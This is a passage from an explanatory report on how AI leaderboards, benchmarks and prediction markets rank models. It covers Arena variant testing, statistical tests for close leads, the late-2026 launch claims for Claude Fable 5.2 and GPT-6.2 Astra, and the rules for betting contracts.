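LMArena has not adopted the paper's two main proposals: publishing the score of every variant tested and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Outsiders still can't calculate the winner's curse for a particular launch because they don't know how many variants were tested. They may also have less data to check. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but in its 2026 policy it promises only portions of the data.

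Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated their main findings when they presented the paper at NeurIPS in 2025, after Arena had replied to it. The two sides still disagree about whether labs had equal access in practice and whether tuning a model to Arena's voters is a distortion or an improvement.

### Why a prize for rank rewards extra tries

In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed contests that reward rank alone, such as several managers competing for one promotion. Each contestant's output is effort plus luck, and only the order of the outputs matters. A contestant keeps adding effort until

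(prize for winning − prize for losing) × g = cost of a little more effort,

where g is how much one more unit of output raises the chance of winning. It is largest when the contestants are evenly matched.

If two Arena models have 3,000 votes each, one extra point raises a model's chance of scoring higher by 4.4 percentage points when the two are equally good, but by only 0.4 when they are 20 points apart. Labs near the top therefore have the strongest reason to look for another point. Lazear and Rosen wrote about effort that produces something useful, but first place on a leaderboard brings the same reward whether the point came from a better model, friendlier formatting or luck, so a lab that cares only about rank will use whichever is easiest.

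Testing more variants takes little extra work for a lab that already has several candidates. If two labs have equally good models, and one publishes the best-scoring of N variants while the other tests only one, the first lab ranks higher with probability N/(N + 1), which is 91% for 10 variants and 96% for 27. If its models are truly 30 points worse, testing 27 variants gives it only around a 1% chance. The temptation to test many variants grows when fewer votes are collected, because real differences in quality then affect the result less, while 27 tries between equals still win 96% of the time. If every lab tests 27 variants, none gains an advantage, but all the launch scores are inflated.

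The same competition can also produce better models. Arena argues that labs have always tried many variants privately, and that testing them on the site lets the public influence which one they release. According to The Decoder, when critics complained that labs were tuning their models to Arena, it answered that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

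Models have certainly made progress that luck can't explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was ahead of the experimental Maverick in April 2025, was roughly 85 points behind the leader in November 2026. That gap is more than six times what choosing the best of 27 identical variants would produce, and it implies that the new leader would win about 62% of votes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gain may come from tuning to voters' tastes. Labs also compete for customers, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress they would have made without a leaderboard.

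### The Ladder

In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to make extra tries less rewarding in competitions where teams repeatedly submit predictions and an organiser scores them against hidden answers. Each score reveals a little about those answers. A team could submit many sets of random guesses to yes-or-no questions, keep the sets that scored above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined guesses would score well on the hidden questions but no better than chance on new ones.

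The Ladder limits what a team can learn:

1. The organiser keeps the team's best published score.
2. When the team submits a new entry, the organiser scores it without showing the result.
3. If the new score beats the old one by more than a fixed step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again.

A team then learns from most submissions only that there was no clear improvement. Blum and Hardt proved that the published best score stays close to the true value even after a very large number of submissions, each designed using earlier results. A team still gets credit for small real improvements once they add up to more than the step. Another version of the method automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old one.

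On SWE-bench Verified, this step would be 1.7 percentage points if two entries got different results on 14% of the 500 tasks. The median record-breaking gain in 2025 was 0.8 points. But the Ladder only works if teams can't score their own entries, and labs can run many public benchmarks on their own computers as often as they like.

Arena could apply a similar rule because it controls the votes, but it would have to stop telling labs how each private variant scored. It would also need a larger step. If the score of a lab's current model were known almost exactly and none of 27 new variants was any better, there would still be a 99% chance that at least one would outscore it by more than one standard error. To reduce that chance to 5%, the step would have to be 2.9 standard errors, which is 18 points after 3,000 votes.

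If Arena used the same step to decide first place, it would announce a new leader much less often, and the current leader would have an advantage. A newcomer that was truly 10 points better would typically need about 10,000 votes to overtake it, so visitors would sometimes see the second-best model in first place. Collecting fresh votes, and labelling the result preliminary until they arrive, deals with the same noise without favouring the current leader.

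Neither method would have prevented the Maverick episode. The experimental version could have cleared the step and kept its score as fresh votes came in, because visitors liked its answers. Only the rule that the tested and released models must be identical addresses what Meta did.

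## Launch claims for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said that Fable set a new bar in coding, finance and the sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "a new standard for professional work".

Both launches relied on benchmark scores. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of scores without margins of error. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's main claims as single figures too. Because of the release dates, Anthropic compared Fable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched in September, not with GPT-6.2 Astra.

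Anthropic's table gives Fable 12 scores on 11 tests, and Fable leads on 10 of the 12. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, has two scores. Fable leads when graders use a checklist, but Claude Opus 5.5 leads by 15 points on the Elo score, which means it would win about 52% of head-to-head comparisons. Anthropic chose which tests to include, and with 12 comparisons some leads could be due to chance, so each one needs to be checked separately.

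### A clear lead on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human graders judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

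Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The index has 240 projects, and these percentages match 99, 51, 50 and 43 successes. The standard error of Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra is

√( 0.4125 × 0.5875 / 240 + 0.2083 × 0.7917 / 240 ) = 4.1 percentage points,

so the 95% interval for the lead is 20.4 ± 8.1 points.

This formula assumes that the two scores came from separate samples of projects, but both models worked on the same ones. A paired calculation would need the result for each project, though the totals are enough to work out the maximum width of its interval. The interval would be widest if the two models had succeeded on entirely different projects, 149 in all, and the lead would then be 20.4 ± 9.6 points. Fable is therefore clearly ahead however the successes overlap, and its lead remains statistically significant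 after correcting for all the other comparisons in the table.

Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) highlighted this result as a large and important gain, but noted that Fable improved little over Opus 5.5 on some other benchmarks. Anthropic ran Fable at "high" effort on this test, while most of the other scores in the table come from each model's highest effort setting. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Fable.

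It also doesn't show that Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra. By the unpaired formula, the newer Astra would have to succeed on at least 79 projects (33%), 29 more than its predecessor, for its score to be statistically indistinguishable from Fable's. An improvement of that size is possible, since Fable gained 56 projects between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 places AI agents in interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, remember what they find and plan. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% only with a special test setup, and 70.3% with the standard one. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, 8.7 points more than Astra.

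The setups differ in their harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, called a provider adapter, suits the way OpenAI's models work.

GPT-6 Astra's scores had split the same way in September. According to EconoTimes (2026), the lower score came from the standard harness at maximum effort and the higher one from the adapter at high effort. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

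Constantin's headline is overstated, because a weak model would not reach 99.9% with the same adapter. Both scores measure a model and its harness together. For GPT-6.2 Astra, switching harnesses changed the score by 29.7 points, more than three times Fable's lead on the standard harness.

A comparison of 100% with 79% mixes the two setups. The standard scores show which model copes better under identical conditions, and they favour Fable. Comparing what each company's technology can do at its best would require letting each model use a harness adapted to it. Fable could at most tie on that comparison, since Astra already has the maximum score. Astra's adapter scores are also too close to the maximum to measure progress. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are 0.1 points apart with the adapter but 7.6 points apart without it.

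Fable's lead on the standard harness may not be statistically clear either, because an interactive test has far fewer items than a multiple-choice exam. With 55 puzzles, for example, the margin of error on the 8.7-point lead could be as large as ±16 points if the models' results were unrelated. It would be smaller if both models tended to struggle with the same puzzles.

### Tasks that another model finished

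OpenAI's most direct claim against Fable concerns Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2系列* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, includes OpenAI's own qualification that Fable's published score leaves out nine tasks on which a fallback model did some of the work.

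Fable has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. When they flag a request, another Claude model usually answers it instead. An evaluator can leave these tasks out, count them as failures, or accept the other model's answer.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI tried two of these rules on an earlier version, Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Claude Opus 4.8 retried the questions Fable had refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. Its average across all the firm's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

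The first rule shows what a customer would get with the fallback switched on, and the second shows what Fable 5 would do alone with its safeguards in place. Neither figure is a mistake, but a leaderboard has to use the same rule for every model.

The nine missing tasks on Agents' Last Exam probably matter much less. If the test has N tasks and Fable scores s on the other N − 9, succeeding on all nine would raise its score by 9(1 − s)/N. With 164 tasks or more, the gain is always less than 5.5 points, so the missing tasks could not have put Fable ahead. They could still make the lead too small to be statistically clear.

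### How a paired test can settle a close result

Whether a lead is clear also depends on how often the two models succeed on different tasks. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 questions, and A gets 380 right (76%) and B gets 360 right (72%).

A's 95% interval runs from 72.3% to 79.7% and overlaps with B's, which runs from 68.1% to 75.9%. Treating the scores as separate samples gives A a lead of 4 ± 5.4 points, so either could be ahead.

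Now suppose the evaluator publishes this breakdown:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 340 | 40 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 100 |

The models differ on only 60 questions, and A is right on 40 of them. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. Sixty tosses give a split of 40 to 20 or more extreme, in either direction, only 1.3% of the time. The psychologist Quinn McNemar published this test in 1947. The matching interval uses

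SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n,

where b and c are the numbers of questions that only A or only B got right, and n is the total. With b = 40, c = 20 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.5 points and A's lead is 4 ± 3.0 points. A is ahead.

The same two totals can also come from a much less certain result. If A alone had been right on 90 questions and B alone on 70, the scores would still be 76% and 72%, but a split at least that uneven would occur by luck about 13% of the time. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell these cases apart. Labs could fix this by also publishing, for each comparison, how many questions only A got right (b) and how many only B got right (c).

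A small lead takes roughly 3.84 × d / g² tasks to establish, where d is the share of tasks on which the models differ and g is the lead, both as fractions. The next table applies this formula to some of the November leads, assuming that graders pass or fail each task and that the models differ on 20% of tasks.

| Test | Models compared | Lead in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra over Fable 5.2 | 5.5 | 250 |
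| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra | 4.4 | 400 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Fable 5.2 over Opus 5.5 | 3.6 | 590 |
| AutomationBench | Gemini 4 Carbon over Fable 5.2 | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | Fable 5.2 over Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.9 | 9,500 |

Tests of long, realistic work rarely have more than a few hundred tasks, because each is expensive to write and grade. A test of that size could therefore establish the first lead, but the last is almost certainly too small. For Agents' Last Exam, the required number of tasks doubles to about 500 if the models differ on 40% of them.

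### Noise from repeated runs and from computers

An AI agent's score can vary widely between runs of the same test. Suppose a test has 89 tasks, as the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.0 does. An agent always passes 40 of them, always fails 19, and has an even chance on each of the other 30. Its score will average 62%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs. More than a third of the time, two runs of the same agent will differ by at least four tasks, or 4.5 points, which is about the size of Fable's lead on FrontierSWE.

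Averaging five runs would reduce the standard deviation to 1.4 points, but the uncertainty from having only 89 tasks would remain, because the agent would attempt the same tasks each time.

Differences in computing resources are harder to deal with, since more runs on the same computers repeat the same error. Anthropic measured their effect in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model and varying the memory and processing power available for each task. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones, partly because strict limits made programs crash through no fault of the agent. Such infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts under strict limits and 0.5% without limits.

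Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented errors. Beyond that, it let the agent solve problems in ways that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. Raising the limits therefore shifts the advantage from agents that write economical code to agents that use whatever is available. Five times the memory made a smaller difference on SWE-bench, about 1.5 points. Anthropic advised readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless evaluators had documented and matched the setups.

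Its own November table does not always compare models at the same settings. On FrontierCode, Fable's 49.1% comes from "xhigh" effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon's 41.1% comes from medium effort. A lab that tries several settings and reports the best score also benefits somewhat from luck, as it does when it reports the best of several model variants.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on the index in November, and Epoch then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

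Averaging percentages from different tests wouldn't work well, because some tests are much harder than others and not every model has taken all of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe Epoch's solution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

The formula has the same shape as Bradley-Terry, with the benchmark as the opponent. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as on Arena, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

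For a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.08, the formula predicts that a model at 174 will score 58% and a model at 169 will score 48%. If the difficulty is 130 and the slope is the same, it predicts scores of 97% and 96%. Easy tests therefore barely help the index distinguish the leading models.

The limited number of questions on each test adds uncertainty to an index score, but the choice of tests probably matters more. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A few more coding tests in the index could have reversed the overall order.

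For example, suppose a model's results on different benchmarks scatter around its true capability with a standard deviation of 4 index points, and the index uses 12 benchmarks. The standard error of one score would be 4/√12, or about 1.2 points, and the margin of error for the difference between two models would be about ±3.2 points. These figures are invented but consistent with the spread in Lee's results. A 5-point lead would then be clear, but the 2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 would not.

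Scores can also change after publication. GPT-6 Astra's score had risen from 166 to 169 by the time Fable 5.2 passed it. Epoch fits all the scores together, so new benchmark results can shift an older model's score, although a different effort setting could also explain the change. When a model's score can move 3 points between reports, a gap of 1 or 2 points at the top is weak evidence of which model is better.

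Calling Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 a record was reasonable, since it was 5 points above the previous high. After GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the index supported only a claim that two models shared the lead.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then fit a curve to a model's successes and failures,

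P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance.

The intervals are very wide for the strongest models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The intervals are this wide mainly because too few tasks are long enough to make a leading model fail. Suppose k is 1 and 20 tasks are about as long as a model's horizon. The model should succeed on 10 of them. A model with twice the horizon should succeed on about 13, and luck could easily produce a difference of three.

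So if two models have horizons of 10 and 20 hours, the data may not show which is ahead. Testing both on the same tasks helps. With intervals this wide, horizon estimates are much better for showing growth over several years, when horizons have doubled many times, than for ranking two models released in the same month.

### Claims of "best"

The best-supported difference between the two November models is in software engineering, where Fable 5.2 appears to be ahead. It beat GPT-6 Astra by 6.3 points on FrontierCode and 4.4 on FrontierSWE. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), an independent comparison, found that GPT-6.2 Astra was no better than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's index for coding agents. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) also describes GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, although it ranks the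 model first overall. These sources used different tests, so a quirk in one harness is unlikely to explain the pattern. There is weaker support for claiming that Fable is the best coding model of all, because Opus 5.5 is only 3.6 points behind it on FrontierCode.

OpenAI's claim about science is broader than the evidence it cited. According to Newsroom America, the company believes GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists. It cited a new high on the Vals Science Index and a Terminal-Bench-Science score 9 points above GPT-6 Astra's. If GPT-6 Astra's score was the 68.1% in Anthropic's table, the new model scored about 77%, compared with 74.6% for Fable 5.2. Under the same assumptions as before, it would take about 1,200 tasks to establish a 2.5-point lead clearly.

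Artificial Analysis confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra led Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers research workflows. But Fable led CritPt, which tests physics reasoning, and HLE-Diamond, which tests reasoning and knowledge. A physicist and a biologist could reasonably prefer different models. A biologist whose requests trigger Fable's safeguards may in practice be choosing between Astra and the less capable Opus model that answers in Fable's place.

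Rankings of general ability differ. Artificial Analysis placed Fable first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on its main index. Kan and colleagues found the reverse order on GDPx, their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. If tasks are graded pass or fail and each model passes about half, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is about ±10 points without pairing their results by task. For a single field with 19 tasks, it is about ±32 points. Neither model was in the top six on Arena's text leaderboard.

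The evidence supports calling Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra the two leading models on broad tests of technical and professional work, but not calling either one the best overall. A model can also rank first and still not be good enough for a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

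## Prediction markets that pay on first place

People who bet on which AI model is best need an answer by a fixed date. Polymarket is a website where people trade shares in future events. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No share does the reverse. Each month the site runs a contract on which company has the best AI model. In practice, that is the company whose model ranks first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month.

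### How much people bet

Polymarket's contract on which company had the best AI model at the end of October 2025 drew $4.7 million in trades, according to *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, a listing on the trading site Accrue. The November contract drew $7.5 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, and Google won both times. Anthropic won in February 2026, when trades totaled $22.5 million, according to Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February?*.

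Around 20 May 2026, Polymarket's market *Which company has the best AI model end of May?* had 10,893 traders and $6 million. The June market, *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, already had 7,380 traders and $5 million with almost six weeks left to run.

These totals count every trade, and many trades have little to do with who is ahead. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* lists $31.1 million in trades on the year-end contract. The largest part, $8.7 million, was on Microsoft, which had a price of 0.1 cents. Traders can buy No shares in such a company for 99.9 cents and wait to collect $1. One trader in Polymarket's *Will Z.ai have the second best AI model on October 31* paid $999 for 1,000 No shares, for a possible profit of only $1.

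### What counts as first

The 2025 contracts went to the company whose model had the highest Arena score. If two companies tied, the one that came first in the alphabet won. The February 2026 contract still worked this way, but by May Polymarket was using a longer rule:

1. Order the models by Arena rank.
2. If models share a rank, order them by Arena score, including decimals that the leaderboard doesn't show.
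3. If they are still tied, use the alphabetical order of the company names.

The 2026 rule almost always picks the same winner as the 2025 rule, because Arena now ranks models by score and gives each its own place. The rules differ mainly when rounded scores are tied. On Arena's page for 22 November 2026, Google's Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points. If they had been the top two, the hidden decimals would have decided the bet under the 2026 rule. A judge who applied the 2025 rule to the displayed scores would have picked Google, because it comes before Meta alphabetically.

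Polymarket's main monthly contract uses Arena's scores without style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. A separate contract, *Which company has top AI model end of June?*, used the adjusted scores and attracted 1,747 traders and $1 million. The two contracts can have different winners on the same day.

Other contracts depend on the ranking of individual models or labs, rather than of companies' top models. Polymarket's *Best AI model on September 21?* paid on a named model and counted any model not on its list as "Other". Polymarket's *Second-best AI Lab end of October?* used a newer Arena column that ranks labs. Both contracts excluded models that Arena marks "AutoEval", even if they had a rank.

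A company can win with a shared first place in Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?*, which opened in April 2026. Several companies can win, either by tying or by leading at different times, so the prices of the 14 companies added up to about 250 cents. Kalshi, an American exchange that offers similar contracts, has one that pays if a company has the top model on any day before a deadline. Rules like this increase the role of luck, because a model that is slightly behind gets many chances to be briefly ahead.

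Kalshi's contract on the top Arena model uses "Rank (UB)", Arena's old rank, which let models share a place when their confidence intervals overlapped. Kalshi breaks ties by Arena score. The model with the highest score is always at least tied for first, because no lower-scoring model can have an interval entirely above its own, so the tiebreak gives it the win.

Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025*, a contract on the brokerage app, would resolve every outcome to No if two models tied under Rank (UB). Arena replaced Rank (UB) with unique places in November 2025, about six weeks before the contract ended. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025), a question on a forecasting site, also relied on Rank (UB) and opened on 14 November, around the time of the change. By July 2026, Robinhood's *Best AI this week* still cited Rank (UB),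 but it broke ties by score, then number of votes, then release date.

### The November table under each rule

The next table applies these rules to the scores IT之家 published for 16 to 22 November 2026. These scores seem to include style control, so they fit the smaller Polymarket contract better than the main one. The last two rows use Arena's old shared ranks.

| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Highest score, then alphabet (Polymarket, 2025) | Google |
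| Rank, unrounded score, then alphabet (Polymarket, 2026) | Google |
| Top named model (Polymarket, weekly) | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Old shared rank, then score (Kalshi) | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| A shared first place is enough | Google and Meta |
| A tie means that every outcome is No (Robinhood, 2025) | None |

Carbon's score of 1527 settles the first four bets, although its interval overlaps those of Argon and Neon, Google's other two leading models.

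Meta's win in the fifth row depends on rounding, because Muse Wonder's interval barely reaches Carbon's. Even without Meta, no Yes shares would pay out under the Robinhood rule, because Google's models would still be tied with each other.

A bet on second place would have been much less certain. Meta ranks second when companies are compared by their best models, 5 points ahead of Anthropic, with a margin of error of about ±8.5.

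### What a price means

According to Polymarket's page for the September contract, a price of 57 cents implies a 57% chance of the outcome. That is reasonable if the outcome is the one defined in the rules, a model's place in a table at noon on a particular day. But on the same page, Polymarket attributed the leader's price to "recent demonstrated gains in large language model reasoning", although traders only needed to predict the model's place in the table.

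A rough calculation can estimate how likely each model in the November table was to have the highest true Arena score. It treats each true score as a bell curve around the published score, with its width set by the published interval. This gives Carbon about an 88% chance, Argon 11% and Neon 1%. Carbon's real chance is probably somewhat lower, because luck helped to put it first.

A share in Carbon would still be worth almost $1 just before a contract on this table ended, if nobody expected the table to change. Traders would know which model was about to be displayed first, and the contract pays on that regardless of the true scores. A price of 90 cents a few minutes earlier might mean that traders saw a 10% chance of a late update. It would not mean that Carbon had a 90% chance of being the better model, even by Arena's measure.

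Weeks before the deadline, a price can be lower than the chance that the current leader is really ahead. 商傳媒's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the October contract's prices on 13 October as 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic and below 1% for OpenAI. Meta's price had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after it released Muse Wonder. By 杨's account, Google's Argon had entered Arena's main table at the start of the month 16 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Much of the other 30% was presumably the chance that another company would release a stronger model in the 18 days left.

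Some prices are hardly informative because few people trade. In the contract on reaching first place by the end of 2026, Alibaba was priced at 9 cents although nobody had traded its shares. By 13 June, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had attracted only 89 traders and about $10,000.

### Kalshi's contract on coding

LiveBench is a benchmark whose operators regularly rewrite its questions so that models can't memorise the answers. Under Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* contract terms, the winner is the company whose model has the highest LiveBench "Coding Average" at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a chosen date. Kalshi ignores later revisions, so a mistake in the table would still count even if LiveBench corrected it an hour later.

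If several companies tie for first, Kalshi splits the dollar between them, so a share in either of two tied companies would pay 50 cents. Polymarket offered a contract on the same average for the end of 2025 but broke ties alphabetically, according to Accrue's *Which company will have the best AI model for coding*. A tie between Anthropic and OpenAI would have paid holders of Anthropic shares the full dollar. Polymarket also checked the table at noon, two hours later than Kalshi usually does, so an update in between could give the two sites different winners.

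商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reported these scores in late August, four months before Kalshi's contract was due to end:

| Place | Model | Company | Coding Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 85.99 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.94 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 Codex | OpenAI | 83.62 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 82.91 |
| 5 | Smaug-Agentic | Abacus.AI | 82.47 |
| 9 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 81.45 |
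| 16 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 78.89 |

The gap between the top two was about 2 points. If those models gave different results on 10% of questions, it would take roughly 900 questions to establish a lead of that size.

Anthropic's shares cost close to 60 cents, but a panel of eight experts gave the company a median chance of 35.0%, slightly below OpenAI's 36.7%. The panel's forecast covered models that might appear before the end of December, so it does not contradict the scores. Seven of the eight thought a Codex-branded version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could change the result more than anything else. Fable 5's lead in August mattered to the bet only if no new model beat it, and both companies had released newer models by November.

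Kalshi also had no contract that covered unlisted companies, such as Abacus.AI. If one of them won, all nine contracts would pay zero, and even someone who had bought all nine would lose the whole amount. The panel put the chance of this at 9.5%.

### Money on a few points

The full dollar depends on who is ahead, so a tiny change in score can be worth a lot to a trader. Carbon received no new votes in the week of the November table, so Argon could only have taken first place by raising its own score. That would have taken about 560 extra wins if all votes counted equally. Muse Wonder would have needed about 780 for Meta to win the company bet.

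Manipulating the ranking is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Voters can't choose which models they see and have to recognise them from their answers, and Arena may discard their votes. Still, someone with a large bet would have a reason to try. Kalshi's coding contract sets a position accountability level of $25,000 for each trader and company, the size at which an exchange may start to question a position. That limits the reward for manipulation somewhat, though a trader could use several people's accounts.

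Some contracts depend on a model's score. In June 2026, traders traded about $500,000 on whether Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena with at least 1520, 1530, 1540 or 1550 points. Prices settled on yes for 1530 and no for 1540. A model with 4,000 votes has an interval of about ±11 points, so luck could easily have changed the outcome of at least one of these bets.

Knowing release dates gives people inside a lab an advantage, even without manipulation. According to 杨, Carbon took first place from Argon on 29 October, two days before the monthly deadline. This did not affect a bet on Google, but it would have changed the winner of a contract on named models. An employee who knew the release date could have bet accordingly. Arena also tests unreleased models and shares their scores privately, so staff at Arena and the lab may know before traders do how a model is likely to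 rank.

The crypto wallet Solflare's listing for a related contract, *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?*, bars trading by employees of the organisation that supplies the result and by anyone with material non-public information. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer who allegedly used confidential company data to make $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Fortune's *Polymarket* news page. In *When Will We Reach AGI*, a newsletter from The Information, Drew described companies scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information.

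The charges against the engineer are not evidence that anyone has rigged a leaderboard. It is still conjecture that traders have cast Arena votes to win a bet, or that a lab has moved a release date because of a bet. The second seems particularly unlikely, since a large lab gains far more from a launch than it could win in these markets.

### Why a contract needs a fixed rule

Traders need to know in advance what will settle a bet. A contract on which model is "really" best would invite argument, since even much simpler questions have led to disputes. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a contract on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform before the end of the year. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers, traders disagreed over whether it was "live", and the dispute went to a vote.

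*It's Not on the House*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes a similar dispute over whether Cardi B had performed at the Super Bowl. She danced and mouthed lyrics during the halftime show but did not audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its own terms more strictly. Traders had bet more than $47 million on Kalshi's contract about the show's performers and more than $10 million on Polymarket's.

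The rules for the AI contracts are clear by comparison. They specify a table, a column and an hour, and even the alphabetical tie-break leaves no room for dispute. Traders who have read the rules know they are betting on a published number.

A fixed rule can also allow for statistical ties. An exchange could use Arena's published figures to split the dollar among all the companies whose rank spreads include first place. Traders could then gain less from a few extra votes at the top, but they could profit from small changes at the edge of an interval. In November, a fraction of a point would have decided whether contracts on Meta received a share of the payout.

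Changing the market's title to "Which company will top Arena's text leaderboard at noon on 31 October?" would be simpler. That title would describe the same bet with the same rule, without suggesting that the winner has the best model.

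## How news reports name a winner and how readers take it

On 21 July 2026 the Moroccan newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune reported that Arena had a new leader. Elmarhar (2026), in *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*, wrote that Claude Fable 5 was first, that Anthropic had taken the top five places, and that one company was "dominating almost everyone else". The article gave the models' ranks but no scores or margins of error.

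IT之家 had reported the scores and intervals a day earlier, in its weekly table for 13 to 19 July. Fable 5 had 1507 ± 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, had 1504 ± 4. If the errors were independent, Fable 5's lead was 3 ± 8 points. The table shows no change in Fable 5's place from the week before, so it was not a new leader.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 remained statistically tied as votes accumulated. In IT之家's table for the week ending 6 September, Fable 5 had three times as many votes and led Opus 4.6 by 2 ± 6 points. By 22 November, each model had more than 45,000 votes and the gap was 1 ± 5 points. Models from Google and Meta had overtaken both by then.

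Elmarhar's claim about the company had better support. Fable 5 was 14 ± 11 points ahead of the best model from any other developer, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and two more Anthropic models also led Muse Spark by more than the margin of error. But a 14-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, which is too small a margin to call domination, and Anthropic held fifth place by only one point.

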